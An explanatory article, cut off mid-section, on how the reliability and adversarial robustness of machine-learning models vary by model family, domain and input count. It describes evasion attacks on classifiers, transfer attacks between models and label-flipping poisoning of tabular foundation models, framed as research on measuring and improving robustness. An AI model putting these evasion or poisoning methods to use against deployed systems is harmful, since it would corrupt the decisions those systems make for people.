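# How the dependability of machine-learning models varies with model type, application domain and number of inputs

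## What does dependability mean for a machine-learning model?

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, rather than a procedure that a programmer writes step by step. A model might return a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a risk score from a credit application, or the next word from the start of a sentence. Dependability is the extent to which people can justifiably trust these answers. It varies with the model family (the class of learning algorithm used), the application domain (the kind of data and task), and the number of inputs (the separate values that describe one case). A credit application may have twenty inputs, while a small colour photograph has thousands.

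### The engineering vocabulary

The term "dependability" comes from computer engineering. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the definitions that much later work on machine learning borrows. The original definition of dependability is the ability to deliver a service that users can justifiably trust. An alternative definition, which gives a criterion for deciding whether a system is dependable, is the ability to avoid service failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

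In their scheme, dependability includes availability (readiness for correct service), reliability (continuity of correct service), safety (no catastrophic consequences for users or surroundings), integrity (no improper alterations to the system) and maintainability (the ability to undergo changes and repairs). They treat robustness as a secondary attribute, defined as dependability with respect to external faults, which originate outside the system.

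A fault causes an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's internal state. The error may then cause a failure, which occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. Suppose a programmer types the wrong tax rate for one region. This fault stays dormant until a customer from that region places an order. The wrong total stored in memory is then the error, and the failure occurs when the invoice goes out. If a check catches the wrong total before then, the error does not cause a failure.

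Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, applies the same chain to learned models. Limits in the training data or in the model's architecture leave the fitted model with an insufficiency. Certain inputs, which he calls triggering conditions, expose it and produce a wrong output, and the wrong output becomes a failure if nothing downstream compensates. A diagnostic model fitted almost entirely to X-rays of adults could carry such a weakness for years in a hospital that treats no children. (Faults in the hardware that runs a model are a separate matter, which established safety standards cover, and they stay out of the comparison.)

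A failure is harder to trace back to its fault in a learned model than in a conventional program, where an engineer can find the line with the wrong tax rate and correct it. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) names the data and the model as the two main sources of faults, and notes that *n* potential faults in the data and *m* in the model give *n* × *m* places to look. In the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), any human action or choice during development that could affect the safety of the whole system counts as a fault. One example is starting a neural network's training with every weight at zero. The paper reports an attempt to trace such faults forward to their effects on safety, which proved intractable in practice because the training phase is too opaque and complex.

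Machine-learning models also lack a complete specification. Nobody can write rules for which arrangements of pixels amount to pneumonia, as the tax code does for invoices, so developers use labelled examples instead. Burton considers a full list of correct outputs infeasible for all but the most trivial applications. Developers can write partial requirements, but these need detail. A requirement to detect a pedestrian in the road, for example, must specify a distance, a degree of occlusion, and how many consecutive misses the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe.

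Learned models can also be expected to give some wrong answers, because learning is statistical. The alternative definition of Avizienis and colleagues, which is based on how often and how badly a system fails, therefore suits these models better than a standard of flawless service. Shaw (2026) similarly argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that assurances about the results of generative AI can only be probabilistic.

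### The properties to compare

Availability, integrity and maintainability depend mostly on the software and organisation around a model. Fewer properties depend on the model itself, so writers on machine learning often define dependability more narrowly. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a model's ability to minimise prediction error at test time. This leaves out whether people can trust the model's confidence figures, which matters to a doctor deciding which diagnoses to double-check. A broader definition that includes the reliability of those figures is more useful for comparing models.

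The American National Standards Institute defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition to language models. For a model that handles one case at a time, reliability is the probability of a correct answer on inputs as they occur in use. Engineers call the probability distribution of those inputs the operational profile. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on one fixed dataset, and it matches reliability only to the extent that the dataset resembles use. Even a small error rate makes failure likely over many cases. If a model is right 99% of the time on independent cases, its probability of handling 100 of them without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about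 37%.

Reliability depends on how often a system fails, while safety also depends on how much harm the failures cause. A reliable system can therefore be unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic. A system that fails often is unreliable but still safe if the failures are harmless.

Robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct under a stated set of changes. Some changes are deliberate, as when an attacker searches for the small alteration that does the most damage. Others are unintentional and come from a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build the model and the data it receives in use. Mohseni and colleagues distinguish shifts in the inputs, such as new weather or heavier image compression, from shifts in how common each answer is, as when a pneumonia model is built on chest X-rays from the summer, when the disease is rare, and then used on winter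 patients. A model can withstand one type of change and not another, so calling it "robust" without specifying the change conveys little.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) notes that the machine-learning literature treats robustness separately from generalization, which is performance on ordinary unseen inputs. A safety analyst has to keep both kinds of failure within one tolerable failure probability. The paper proposes splitting that probability into one share for robustness failures and the rest for generalization failures, but leaves open how to estimate the robustness share.

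Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the observed rate of correct answers. In Burton's example, about 80% of the detections that a model makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Calibration does not imply accuracy. If one patient in ten has pneumonia, a model that reports a 10% risk for every patient is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which patients have it.

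Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data. If a clerk sends a knee X-ray to the pneumonia model, the system should withhold its answer, because neither "pneumonia" nor "healthy" is a sensible reply. Even if the model's confidence scores are well calibrated on chest X-rays, they may be unreliable on knee X-rays.

The last property is openness to proof, which is how far an engineer can prove mathematically, without relying on samples, that a model meets a requirement. One form is certified robustness, a proof that no change to a given input within a set limit alters the model's answer. According to Mohseni and colleagues, formal verification of deep neural networks is NP-hard (nobody knows a fast general method for such problems), while linear and shallow models on low-dimensional sensor data don't have the difficulties that arise with images.

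### Adversarial risk and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that the model gets it wrong. To measure a model's exposure, let *f* be the model, *x* an input, *y* its correct label and *D* the distribution that produces such pairs. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Adversarial risk is then

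$$R_\varepsilon(f)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\,\text{some } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\neq y\,\big].$$

The formula gives the probability that a randomly drawn case has at least one input within distance ε of it that the model gets wrong. When ε is zero, only the original input remains, so the risk equals the ordinary error rate. As ε grows, the risk can only stay level or rise. Experimenters usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This can overstate the model's robustness on those inputs, since a better attack might have found more failures.

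The formula compares the model's answer on the changed input with the correct label of the original input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) calls this the corrupted-instance definition and describes two alternatives. The prediction-change definition compares the model's new answer with its old one, so a wrong answer that doesn't change counts as robust, and a model that gives the same answer to every input has zero risk. The error-region definition compares the new answer with the true label of the changed input. This is closest to what people mean by a mistake, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that it typically can't be measured, because nobody has labelled the changed inputs.

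All three definitions agree when the model is right about the original and the change is too small to alter the true label. When a change does alter the true label, the corrupted-instance definition can count a correct answer as a failure. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) points out that this definition can assign a positive risk even to the best possible classifier. For example, suppose a rule counts 38.0 degrees or more as fever, and a patient's temperature is 37.9. If changes of up to 0.2 degrees are allowed, the temperature can reach 38.1. The rule then correctly answers "fever", but the definition counts this as a failure because the original label was "no fever".

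The double bars in the formula stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Suppose an input consists of three values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), and an attacker changes it to (0.53, 0.16, 0.80). The change is (0.03, −0.04, 0). Its L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05. Its L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, 0.04.

An L-infinity limit of 0.04 lets an attacker change every input value by up to 0.04. The largest possible change then has an L2 length of about 0.07 on an input with three values and about 2.2 on an input with 3,072. Comparisons between small and large inputs therefore depend on which norm the experimenter holds fixed.

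### How the main model families reach a decision

A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Training finds the weights. Logistic regression, a common version, also converts the total into a probability.

The k-nearest-neighbours method stores the training examples themselves. To classify a new case, it finds the *k* stored examples closest to it by a chosen distance measure and takes a majority vote of their labels.

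A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests, usually on one input value at a time, such as whether income is above 30,000 and, if so, whether the applicant is under 25. Each path ends in a leaf. The training examples that reached a leaf determine its output, which is the same for every case that reaches it.

Boosted tree ensembles add together the outputs of many small trees, often hundreds. The training procedure builds them one after another and fits each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. (A random forest, another common ensemble, grows its trees independently and averages them.)

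A neural network passes the input values through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and applies a nonlinear function to the result, for instance by replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer. Training adjusts all the weights together, in small steps that reduce the error on the examples. Large language models are neural networks with billions of weights.

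These constructions suggest that the models respond differently to small changes in input. A linear model's score changes continuously with an input value, whereas a tree's output stays the same until the value crosses a threshold, then changes abruptly.

### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

"Number of inputs" can mean either the ambient dimension or the intrinsic dimension of the data. The ambient dimension is the number of values in one input. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so its ambient dimension is 3,072. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which real data vary.

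When a fixed camera photographs a mug on a turntable, only the angle of the turntable differs from one photograph to the next. If each photograph contains 3,072 numbers, all the possible photographs lie along a single closed curve in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so their intrinsic dimension is one. If the brightness of the lamp can also vary, the intrinsic dimension is two. Collections of real photographs vary in many more ways, but still in far fewer than their pixel count suggests, since 3,072 values picked at random look like static and practically never like a mug.

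### What a dependability figure describes

A dependability figure describes a fitted model together with its data and the changes allowed, not an algorithm alone. Engineers already write their requirements this way. Avizienis and colleagues say that a dependability specification must state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for specified classes of fault and a given environment of use. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) makes the similar point that a system designed for particular hardware needs comparable hardware wherever else it is used.

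*Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the data alone can affect dependability. The researchers trained a small neural network to move a simulated robot to a goal 0 to 50 inches away while a moving obstacle crossed its path. Of 100,000 scenarios spread evenly across goals, obstacle speeds and starting times, the robot succeeded in 90.35%, missed the goal without a collision in 4.18%, and hit the obstacle in 5.47%.

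Every collision occurred with a goal at 38.47 inches or beyond. Based on these results, the expected collision rate is zero in a workplace where all goals lie within 30 inches. For the same network, with the same weights, the rate rises to about 13.7% if all goals lie between 30 and 50 inches and the speeds and starting times are unchanged.

An algorithm's name specifies even less, because it doesn't fix the weights either. Two boosted tree ensembles trained on different data are different models, and a robust accuracy for either has no definite meaning without the test data, the perturbation budget and the norm. If two studies differ in any of these, the gap between their figures may have nothing to do with the algorithms.

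## Why do model families react differently to small input changes?

A classifier's decision boundary is the surface separating inputs that get different answers. A small change to an input near this boundary can change the answer. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, express this as a minimisation problem: for a model *c* and an input *x*, find the nearest input *x′* for which *c*(*x′*) differs from *c*(*x*). The distance between *x* and *x′* is the smallest perturbation budget with which an attacker can succeed. Adversarial risk at a budget ε is the share of cases the model already gets wrong, plus the share it gets right that lie within ε of the boundary.

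Each model family has its own formula for this distance. An example with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, is small enough to calculate by hand. The case to classify is (0.5, 0.5). Its correct label is positive, and all the models below classify it correctly before its inputs change.

### Linear models

A linear model computes a score **w**·**x** + *b* and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. A change **δ** to the input moves the score by **w**·**δ**, so the attacker looks for the change that moves the score furthest for its size. Under an L2 budget, the best change points straight along the weights, and a step of length *r* moves the score by *r* times the Euclidean length of **w**. Under an L-infinity budget, the attacker can change every value by the full allowance, each in the harmful direction, which moves the score by the allowance times the sum of the absolute weights. Either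 way,

$$\text{distance to the boundary}=\frac{|\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x+b|}{\lVert\mathbf w\rVert_*}.$$

The denominator is the dual norm of the weights. It equals their Euclidean length when the input change is measured in the L2 norm, and the sum of their absolute values when the change is measured in the L-infinity norm.

The score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 0.2 is 0.3 at (0.5, 0.5). The weights have length √5, or about 2.236, so the L2 distance to the boundary where the score is zero is 0.3/2.236 ≈ 0.134. The absolute values of the weights add up to 3, so the L-infinity distance is 0.3/3 = 0.10. If an attacker lowers *x*₁ by 0.1 and raises *x*₂ by 0.1, the score is zero, and any further step in the same direction makes the answer negative.

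A large score doesn't imply a large distance from the boundary. Multiplying the weights and the constant *b* by ten raises a score of 0.3 to 3 but doesn't move the boundary.

How training spreads the weights also matters. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all input values, and its dual norm is the largest absolute weight. A model that concentrates its weight on a few inputs is therefore easy to fool with a small L1 change. Kantchelian and colleagues found that, on images of handwritten digits, logistic regression with a penalty that drives many weights to zero was significantly easier to fool than logistic regression with a penalty that keeps all weights moderate.

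### Nearest neighbours

With *k* = 1, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the closest training example. Suppose that the only two examples are a positive one at **p** = (0.6, 0.4) and a negative one at **n** = (0.2, 0.6). The boundary consists of the points equally far from both, which form a straight line halfway between them. The L2 distance from an input **x** to that line is

$$\frac{\lVert\mathbf x-\mathbf n\rVert^2-\lVert\mathbf x-\mathbf p\rVert^2}{2\,\lVert\mathbf p-\mathbf n\rVert}.$$

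At (0.5, 0.5) the distance is (0.10 − 0.02)/(2 × 0.447) = 0.089. For L-infinity changes, replacing the Euclidean length (0.447) with the sum of the absolute differences between **p** and **n** (0.6) gives a distance of 0.067.

A full training set produces a boundary with many flat pieces, each halfway between two neighbouring examples of different classes. One mislabelled example among hundreds of correct ones creates a small pocket of wrong answers around itself. A larger *k* removes such pockets. With *k* = 5, an attacker has to move the input to where at least three of the five closest examples have the wrong label.

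How large *k* has to be depends on the data. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) proves that in regions where the inputs don't determine the label, as when two patients with identical measurements have different outcomes, robustness for any fixed *k* falls to zero as the training set grows without limit. More training data puts more examples of both labels near each input, so an attacker can find a cluster of examples with the other label ever closer to it.

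In theory, the remedy is to let *k* grow with the data. If *k* is at least of the order of √(*dn* log *n*), where *d* is the number of inputs and *n* the number of training examples, the robustness approaches that of the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier given the true probabilities. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, a constant of one gives about 22,700 neighbours, more than a third of the training images. The paper calls such values too high for practical use and instead proposes a one-neighbour classifier with a modified training set. In its experiments, this classifier outperformed or roughly matched both the standard method and adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data.

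*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) takes a related approach that also works for other classifiers that rely directly on stored examples. Its defence, adversarial pruning, removes some training examples before fitting the classifier. The geometry above suggests why this can help. When two examples of different classes are very close together, the boundary has to pass between them, and removing one lets the boundary move away from the other. Pruned classifiers were more robust than both undefended and adversarially trained ones. The paper also found that the measured distance could differ greatly between attack algorithms, so a large distance may only reflect a poor attack.

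### Decision trees

Each leaf of a decision tree corresponds to a box in the input space, whose sides are set by the thresholds on its path. To reach a leaf with a different answer, an attacker only has to change the values that fail a test on the path to that leaf. The L-infinity distance to the leaf is the largest of these changes, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. The distance to a wrong answer is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different label.

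The simplest tree is a stump, which has a single test. If a stump classifies an input as positive when *x*₁ exceeds 0.38, the distance from (0.5, 0.5) to the decision boundary is 0.12 in both norms, because only *x*₁ affects the result.

A decision tree's output changes only when an input crosses a threshold, so the tree can be very stable for one case and fragile for another. If a tree rejects loan applicants with an income of 30,000 or less, an applicant earning 45,000 is far from rejection, but one earning 30,010 would be rejected if their income were just 10 lower. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this fragility, because it chooses each threshold by how well it separates the labels, regardless of how close the nearest examples are.

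A boosted ensemble may contain a thousand trees with thresholds spread across hundreds of inputs, so a small change to many inputs can cross dozens of thresholds at once. Each crossing may shift the total score only slightly, but the shifts add up.

### Neural networks

A neural network has no single set of weights that multiplies the input values, but near any one input its score behaves almost like a linear model's. The gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each input value, takes the place of the weights. This gives a first-order estimate of the distance: the gap between the score of the correct answer and that of its closest rival, divided by the dual norm of the gradient of that gap. A network with a steep local slope is easier to fool than one with the same gap and a gentle slope. (The slope can itself depend on the number of inputs.)

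The estimate fails when the slope changes on the way to the boundary. Suppose a network has a gap of 0.3 at (0.5, 0.5) and the same slope as the linear model, 2.236 in the steepest direction. The first-order distance is again 0.134. But if a unit inside the network switches on after a step of 0.05 and doubles the slope, the remaining gap of 0.188 closes after another 0.042, so the answer changes at a distance of 0.092. The estimate can also be too small, if the network is steep at the input and flattens out before the boundary.

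### The ranking depends on the norm

The exact distances for the other models are as follows.

| Model | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear model | 0.134 | 0.100 |
| Stump | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 1-nearest-neighbour | 0.089 | 0.067 |

An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.125 can fool the stump but not the linear model. With an L-infinity budget of 0.11, the reverse is true. The linear model is more vulnerable under L-infinity because the attacker can change both inputs by the full budget at once, which doesn't help against a stump that tests only one of them.

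These numbers also don't give a general ranking of the families. If the stump's threshold were 0.49 instead of 0.38, its distance would be 0.01 and it would be by far the easiest to fool. With a negative example further away, the nearest-neighbour classifier could be the hardest to fool. Any general difference between families has to come from the boundaries that training tends to produce on real data.

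### Why trees resist gradient attacks

Most attacks on neural networks follow the gradient. They calculate how the score changes with each input value, take a small step in the most harmful direction, and repeat. This procedure fails on the stump. The stump's output is constant around (0.5, 0.5), so the gradient is zero and gives no direction, even though a step of just over 0.12 would change the answer. The gradient of a tree ensemble is also zero almost everywhere. If a gradient attack on one finds nothing, we can therefore conclude only that the method was unsuitable.

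Attackers can get around a decision tree's lack of a usable gradient in several ways. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses an attack by Cheng and colleagues that needs only the model's answers. The attack picks a direction from the input, finds the distance to the decision boundary by repeated halving, and then adjusts the direction to shorten that distance. This works because the distance usually changes smoothly with the direction, although the tree's output doesn't change smoothly with the input. Chen and colleagues point out that many defences proposed for neural networks had also worked by obscuring the gradient, and that a later attack got past them.

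Nearest-neighbour classifiers can look robust for a similar reason. In an MNIST experiment in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), a gradient attack with a budget of 0.5 reduced a robust neural network's accuracy to 0%, while nearest neighbours kept 78% accuracy. The paper also describes an attack designed for nearest neighbours, which moves an image away from neighbours of its own class and towards those of other classes. The images from this attack began to look like digits of the wrong class, unlike those from the attack on the network.

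*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) summarises a geometric argument that this difference is real. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell claim that, under certain assumptions, nearest neighbours are naturally robust to changes that lead away from the surface on which real data lie. For the mug on the turntable, such a change would be faint static over the photograph. Static makes the photograph less similar to all the stored photographs by about the same amount, so the closest one is likely to remain the closest. This does not protect against a change that moves the photograph along the curve, towards another view of the mug.

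### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

Trees do make it easier to measure robustness exactly, because their output is constant between thresholds and so only finitely many combinations of test results matter. Kantchelian and colleagues turned the search for the closest input that produces a wrong answer into a mixed integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem for which standard solvers exist.

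The solver decides whether the changed input lies above or below each threshold in the ensemble. These decisions must be consistent (a value below 0.3 is also below 0.5), lead to exactly one leaf in each tree, and give leaf outputs that add up to the opposite answer. The solver then looks for the valid combination with the smallest change. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an input with a given answer is NP-complete for tree ensembles in general, so some models will take any solver too long, but the running times were acceptable on the ordinary models they tried.

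One study trained models on 11,876 MNIST images of the digits 2 and 6 and tested them on 1,990 more. The test error was 0.20% for a random forest, 0.25% for a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees and for a small neural network, and 1.5% for each of two logistic regressions. For each of 100 test images that every model classified correctly, the study searched for the smallest change that would make a model misclassify it. It measured the size of a change by the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms and by L0, the number of pixels changed.

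The two tree ensembles were the least robust models on all four measures, despite their high accuracy. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which scores an input by its closeness to selected training examples, was apparently the hardest to fool. The comparison isn't quite even, because the solver couldn't handle the support vector machine or the neural network, so the researchers attacked these two with ordinary search methods that may have missed smaller changes. But the solver did handle the linear models exactly, and they were also more robust than the trees. This result counts against a popular explanation of adversarial examples, that neural networks are easy to fool because they are locally linear, since boosted trees are extremely nonlinear and did worse.

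### Training trees for the worst case

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to harden the boosted ensemble. Before adding each new tree, they changed up to 28 pixels in a copy of every training image and added the copies to the training data with the correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds this came to more than 11 million altered images. Accuracy didn't suffer, and the new ensemble resisted L0 changes better than even the support vector machine. But it was more fragile than the original ensemble to L1, L2 and L-infinity changes. The training had covered only changes to a few pixels and gave no protection against faint changes to many.

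Chen and colleagues suggest another reason for this disappointing result. A boosted ensemble keeps its early trees unchanged, and the procedure fitted those trees before it generated the later adversarial images. A neural network trained on adversarial inputs, by contrast, keeps updating all its weights until training ends.

Chen and colleagues' method changes how a tree chooses each split. For each candidate threshold, it finds the training examples whose value lies within ε of it, which an attacker could push to either side. It scores the split as if the attacker had moved these examples in the most damaging way, then picks the split with the best score. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten points in a plane. Ordinary training chooses a horizontal split that classifies 80% of them correctly, but all ten lie so close to it that an attacker can reduce the accuracy to zero. Robust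 training chooses a vertical split that classifies only 70% correctly but keeps that accuracy under attack.

Finding the exact worst case is too slow for large datasets because each example near a split may fall on either side of it. For boosted trees, the method therefore compares only four possibilities: leaving the nearby examples where they are, moving them all left, moving them all right, or swapping the two sides.

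The table below gives the average smallest L-infinity change that altered a correct answer, found with the exact attack of Kantchelian and colleagues. All inputs range from 0 to 1, and the ensembles were built with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Dataset | Inputs | Distance, standard | Distance, robust | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| breast-cancer | 10 | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
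| diabetes | 8 | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| cod-rna | 8 | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| ijcnn1 | 22 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| MNIST, 2 v. 6 | 784 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Robust training increased the distance on every dataset, but by very different amounts. On the MNIST digits, the distance became almost five times as large with almost no loss of accuracy. On cod-rna, a dataset with eight inputs, it grew by about 60%, but accuracy fell by 8.5 percentage points. Distances on three of the four smaller datasets were shorter than for the standard ensemble with 784 inputs, so that ensemble was not the most fragile.

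The choice of attack affected these figures considerably. On the standard MNIST ensemble, the search attack by Cheng and colleagues needed an average change of 0.168, while the exact attack needed only 0.064. The search attack alone would therefore have made the model seem more than twice as robust as it was.

Later work made robust trees more flexible and faster to train. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) minimises a loss that takes the attacker into account at each step of building the tree. Users can write rules about individual inputs to describe what an attacker can do, but the method has to run an iterative solver for each split. GROOT, the algorithm in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020), efficiently computes the worst-case Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels are after a split. Users can also set the proportion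 of cases that an attacker is likely to alter, so that the model loses less accuracy for honest users than it would if it defended against constant attack. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) still used GROOT and TREANT as the state of the art among methods that build a tree one split at a time.

### Tabular foundation models under attack

Neural networks have recently become competitive with boosted trees on tables of data. A tabular foundation model is a transformer (the type of network behind large language models) trained in advance on many tables, usually synthetic ones. To use it on a new table, a user supplies rows with known labels as context, and the model predicts the labels of other rows. The context serves as the training data, but the model's weights don't change.

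Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, along with random forests, XGBoost and five neural networks for tables. Their datasets covered credit (LCLD, 28 inputs), phishing web addresses (URL, 63 inputs) and survival in intensive care (WIDS, 186 inputs). The attacker had full access to the model and could alter test rows within a budget of 0.5, but couldn't change the context or the training data. The altered rows had to remain plausible, for instance without negative salaries.

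They ran a gradient attack, which doesn't apply to the tree ensembles, and a stronger attack that combines it with a genetic search and works on all the models. Their "robust accuracy" is the percentage of truly positive rows that the model still labels positive after an attack.

The combined attack sharply lowered the scores of both kinds of tree ensemble. XGBoost fell from 67.9% to 10.3% on the credit data and from 97.4% to 16.3% on the web addresses. The random forest held up better on these two datasets, ending at 27.5% and 48.3%. But on the intensive-care data it fell from 49.3% to 11.0%, while XGBoost fell from 80.4% to 35.7%. The foundation models ended between 9% and 31% across the three datasets, roughly where XGBoost did.

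The largest differences were within a single family, the neural networks. STG kept 52.6%, 56.9% and 63.6% on the three datasets, more than any other model in the comparison, while TabNet kept 0.3%, 9.1% and 5.5%.

Djilani and colleagues also tested whether altered inputs that fool one model fool others. The table shows the results for some of their models on the credit data. Each row gives the model the attacker used to create the altered inputs, and each column gives the model that classified them. Where the two are the same, the figure is for a direct attack.

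| Attacks created on | STG | VIME | Random forest | XGBoost | TabPFNv2 | TabICL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (no attack) | 66.0 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 | 59.6 | 59.6 |
| STG (network) | 52.6 | 56.4 | 55.4 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 52.2 |
| VIME (network) | 62.1 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 9.9 | 8.8 |
| Random forest | 63.8 | 53.4 | 27.5 | 42.1 | 34.6 | 35.8 |
| XGBoost | 63.8 | 50.7 | 39.2 | 10.3 | 28.8 | 29.7 |
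| TabPFNv2 | 65.0 | 47.5 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 9.2 | 22.7 |
| TabICL | 65.0 | 55.5 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 26.0 | 10.1 |

The random forest appeared to be one of the sturdier models under direct attack, which left it at 27.5%, but rows created to attack VIME, a neural network, reduced it to 6.5%. The direct attack had evidently missed many harmful changes that the attack on the network found. A forest's lack of a gradient is thus little protection if an attacker can train a network on similar data and use its gradient instead.

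Transfer was much weaker on the web addresses, where rows created by attacking VIME left the forest at 80.5% accuracy. Some of the figures for direct attacks would fall further with more computing time. On the same dataset, extending the genetic search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models.

Djilani and colleagues defended the models by replacing context rows with attacked versions that kept their correct labels, without changing the models' weights. Under the combined attack, this raised TabPFNv2's score from 9.0% to 41.2% on the credit data and TabICL's from 20.2% to 75.6% on the web addresses, with little effect on unaltered rows. Adversarial training of the weights helped much less, raising TabPFNv2 only to 12.0% on the credit data. The best adversarially trained conventional network still did better on each dataset, but others failed badly.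 On the credit data, TabNet recognised no positive rows after adversarial training, whether or not they had been attacked.

### When the training rows change

An attacker may also be able to alter the data from which a model learns. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared TabICLv2, a later version of TabICL, with XGBoost on 24 datasets under eight kinds of perturbation. Most of the perturbations changed the context rows, and the study retrained XGBoost on the same altered rows. None involved searching for the worst change to a particular test row, so the accuracy losses are much smaller than those in the attacks by Djilani and colleagues. The figures are average accuracies in per cent.

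| Perturbation | What it does | XGBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | | 86.2 | 88.8 |
| Noise padding | Adds random training rows, half as many as the table already has | 84.7 | 88.2 |
| Hub poisoning | Flips the labels of the training rows that lie closest, on average, to the others | 81.4 | 85.5 |
| Centroid injection | Adds a wrongly labelled training row at the centre of a class | 85.8 | 88.5 |
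| Boundary poisoning | Flips the labels of training rows near the decision boundary | 84.0 | 87.7 |
| Cube warp | Applies a signed cube root to each input | 86.2 | 88.6 |
| Soft-exponential warp | Stretches each input without changing the order of its values | 84.6 | 86.5 |
| Rank warp | Replaces each value with its rank in its column | 78.7 | 78.7 |
| SVD burial | Shrinks the directions in which the rows vary most and enlarges the others | 75.2 | 83.8 |

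The paper briefly defines SVD burial as altering only the test rows, but in its detailed account, SVD burial rescales the training and test rows together.

TabICLv2 kept its lead over XGBoost under every perturbation except the rank warp, where the two models tied. Part of this lead existed before any perturbation. Under centroid injection, for example, both models lost less than half a percentage point, so the 2.7-point gap between them is not evidence that TabICLv2 is more robust. The difference in robustness was clearer under SVD burial, where XGBoost lost 11 points and TabICLv2 lost 5.

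Biloš and colleagues chose the perturbations to test a theory of how these models work. They found that TabPFNv2 behaves as if it took a weighted vote among similar context rows, and TabICLv2 as if it compared the new row with the average of each class. Both resemble nearest-neighbour methods with a learned measure of similarity. Mislabelling rows that are close to many others, or destroying the distances between values, should make their predictions worse.

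Their evidence for this comes mainly from comparing the foundation models with an ordinary neural network that they trained on the same altered rows. Under the rank warp, the network lost 4.3 points and TabICLv2 lost 10.1. Under hub poisoning, the network lost 2.8 points and TabICLv2 lost 3.3. XGBoost fits the theory less well. It doesn't predict by a vote among similar rows, yet it lost 4.8 points under hub poisoning, more than either foundation model, and 7.6 under the rank warp.

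The loss under the rank warp is odd for a tree ensemble. A tree only tests whether a value lies above or below a threshold, so applying the same order-preserving transformation to training and test rows should barely affect it. Consistent with this, XGBoost lost nothing under the cube warp. The rank warp may have caused a loss by putting training and test values on different scales. If it ranked them separately, for instance, the same value would have a different rank in a long column than in a short one. Mitra, a third foundation model in the study, lost only 0.4 points. It first converts each input to quantiles, which discards the original scale.

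## Among neural networks, does architecture or training decide robustness?

In Djilani and colleagues' tests on credit data, the neural networks STG and TabNet scored more than 50 percentage points apart under the same attack. Networks can differ in architecture (the types of layer and how they connect) and in training. Most experiments that separate the effects of the two use image classifiers, which come in two main designs.

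A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, so its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches. Its layers use self-attention, in which each patch takes in information from all the others, in proportions that depend on the image.

### The early case for transformers

The first comparisons favoured transformers. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021), the small transformer ViT-S/16 had a robust accuracy of 48.1%, compared with 6.1% for ShuffleNet, a compact convolutional network, at the same perturbation budget. Both figures were measured with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard robustness test for image classifiers.

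*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) argued that comparisons of this kind were unfair. Researchers had typically compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, with a transformer that had about 86 million. They had also trained the two on different data, for different lengths of time, and with different augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and blends).

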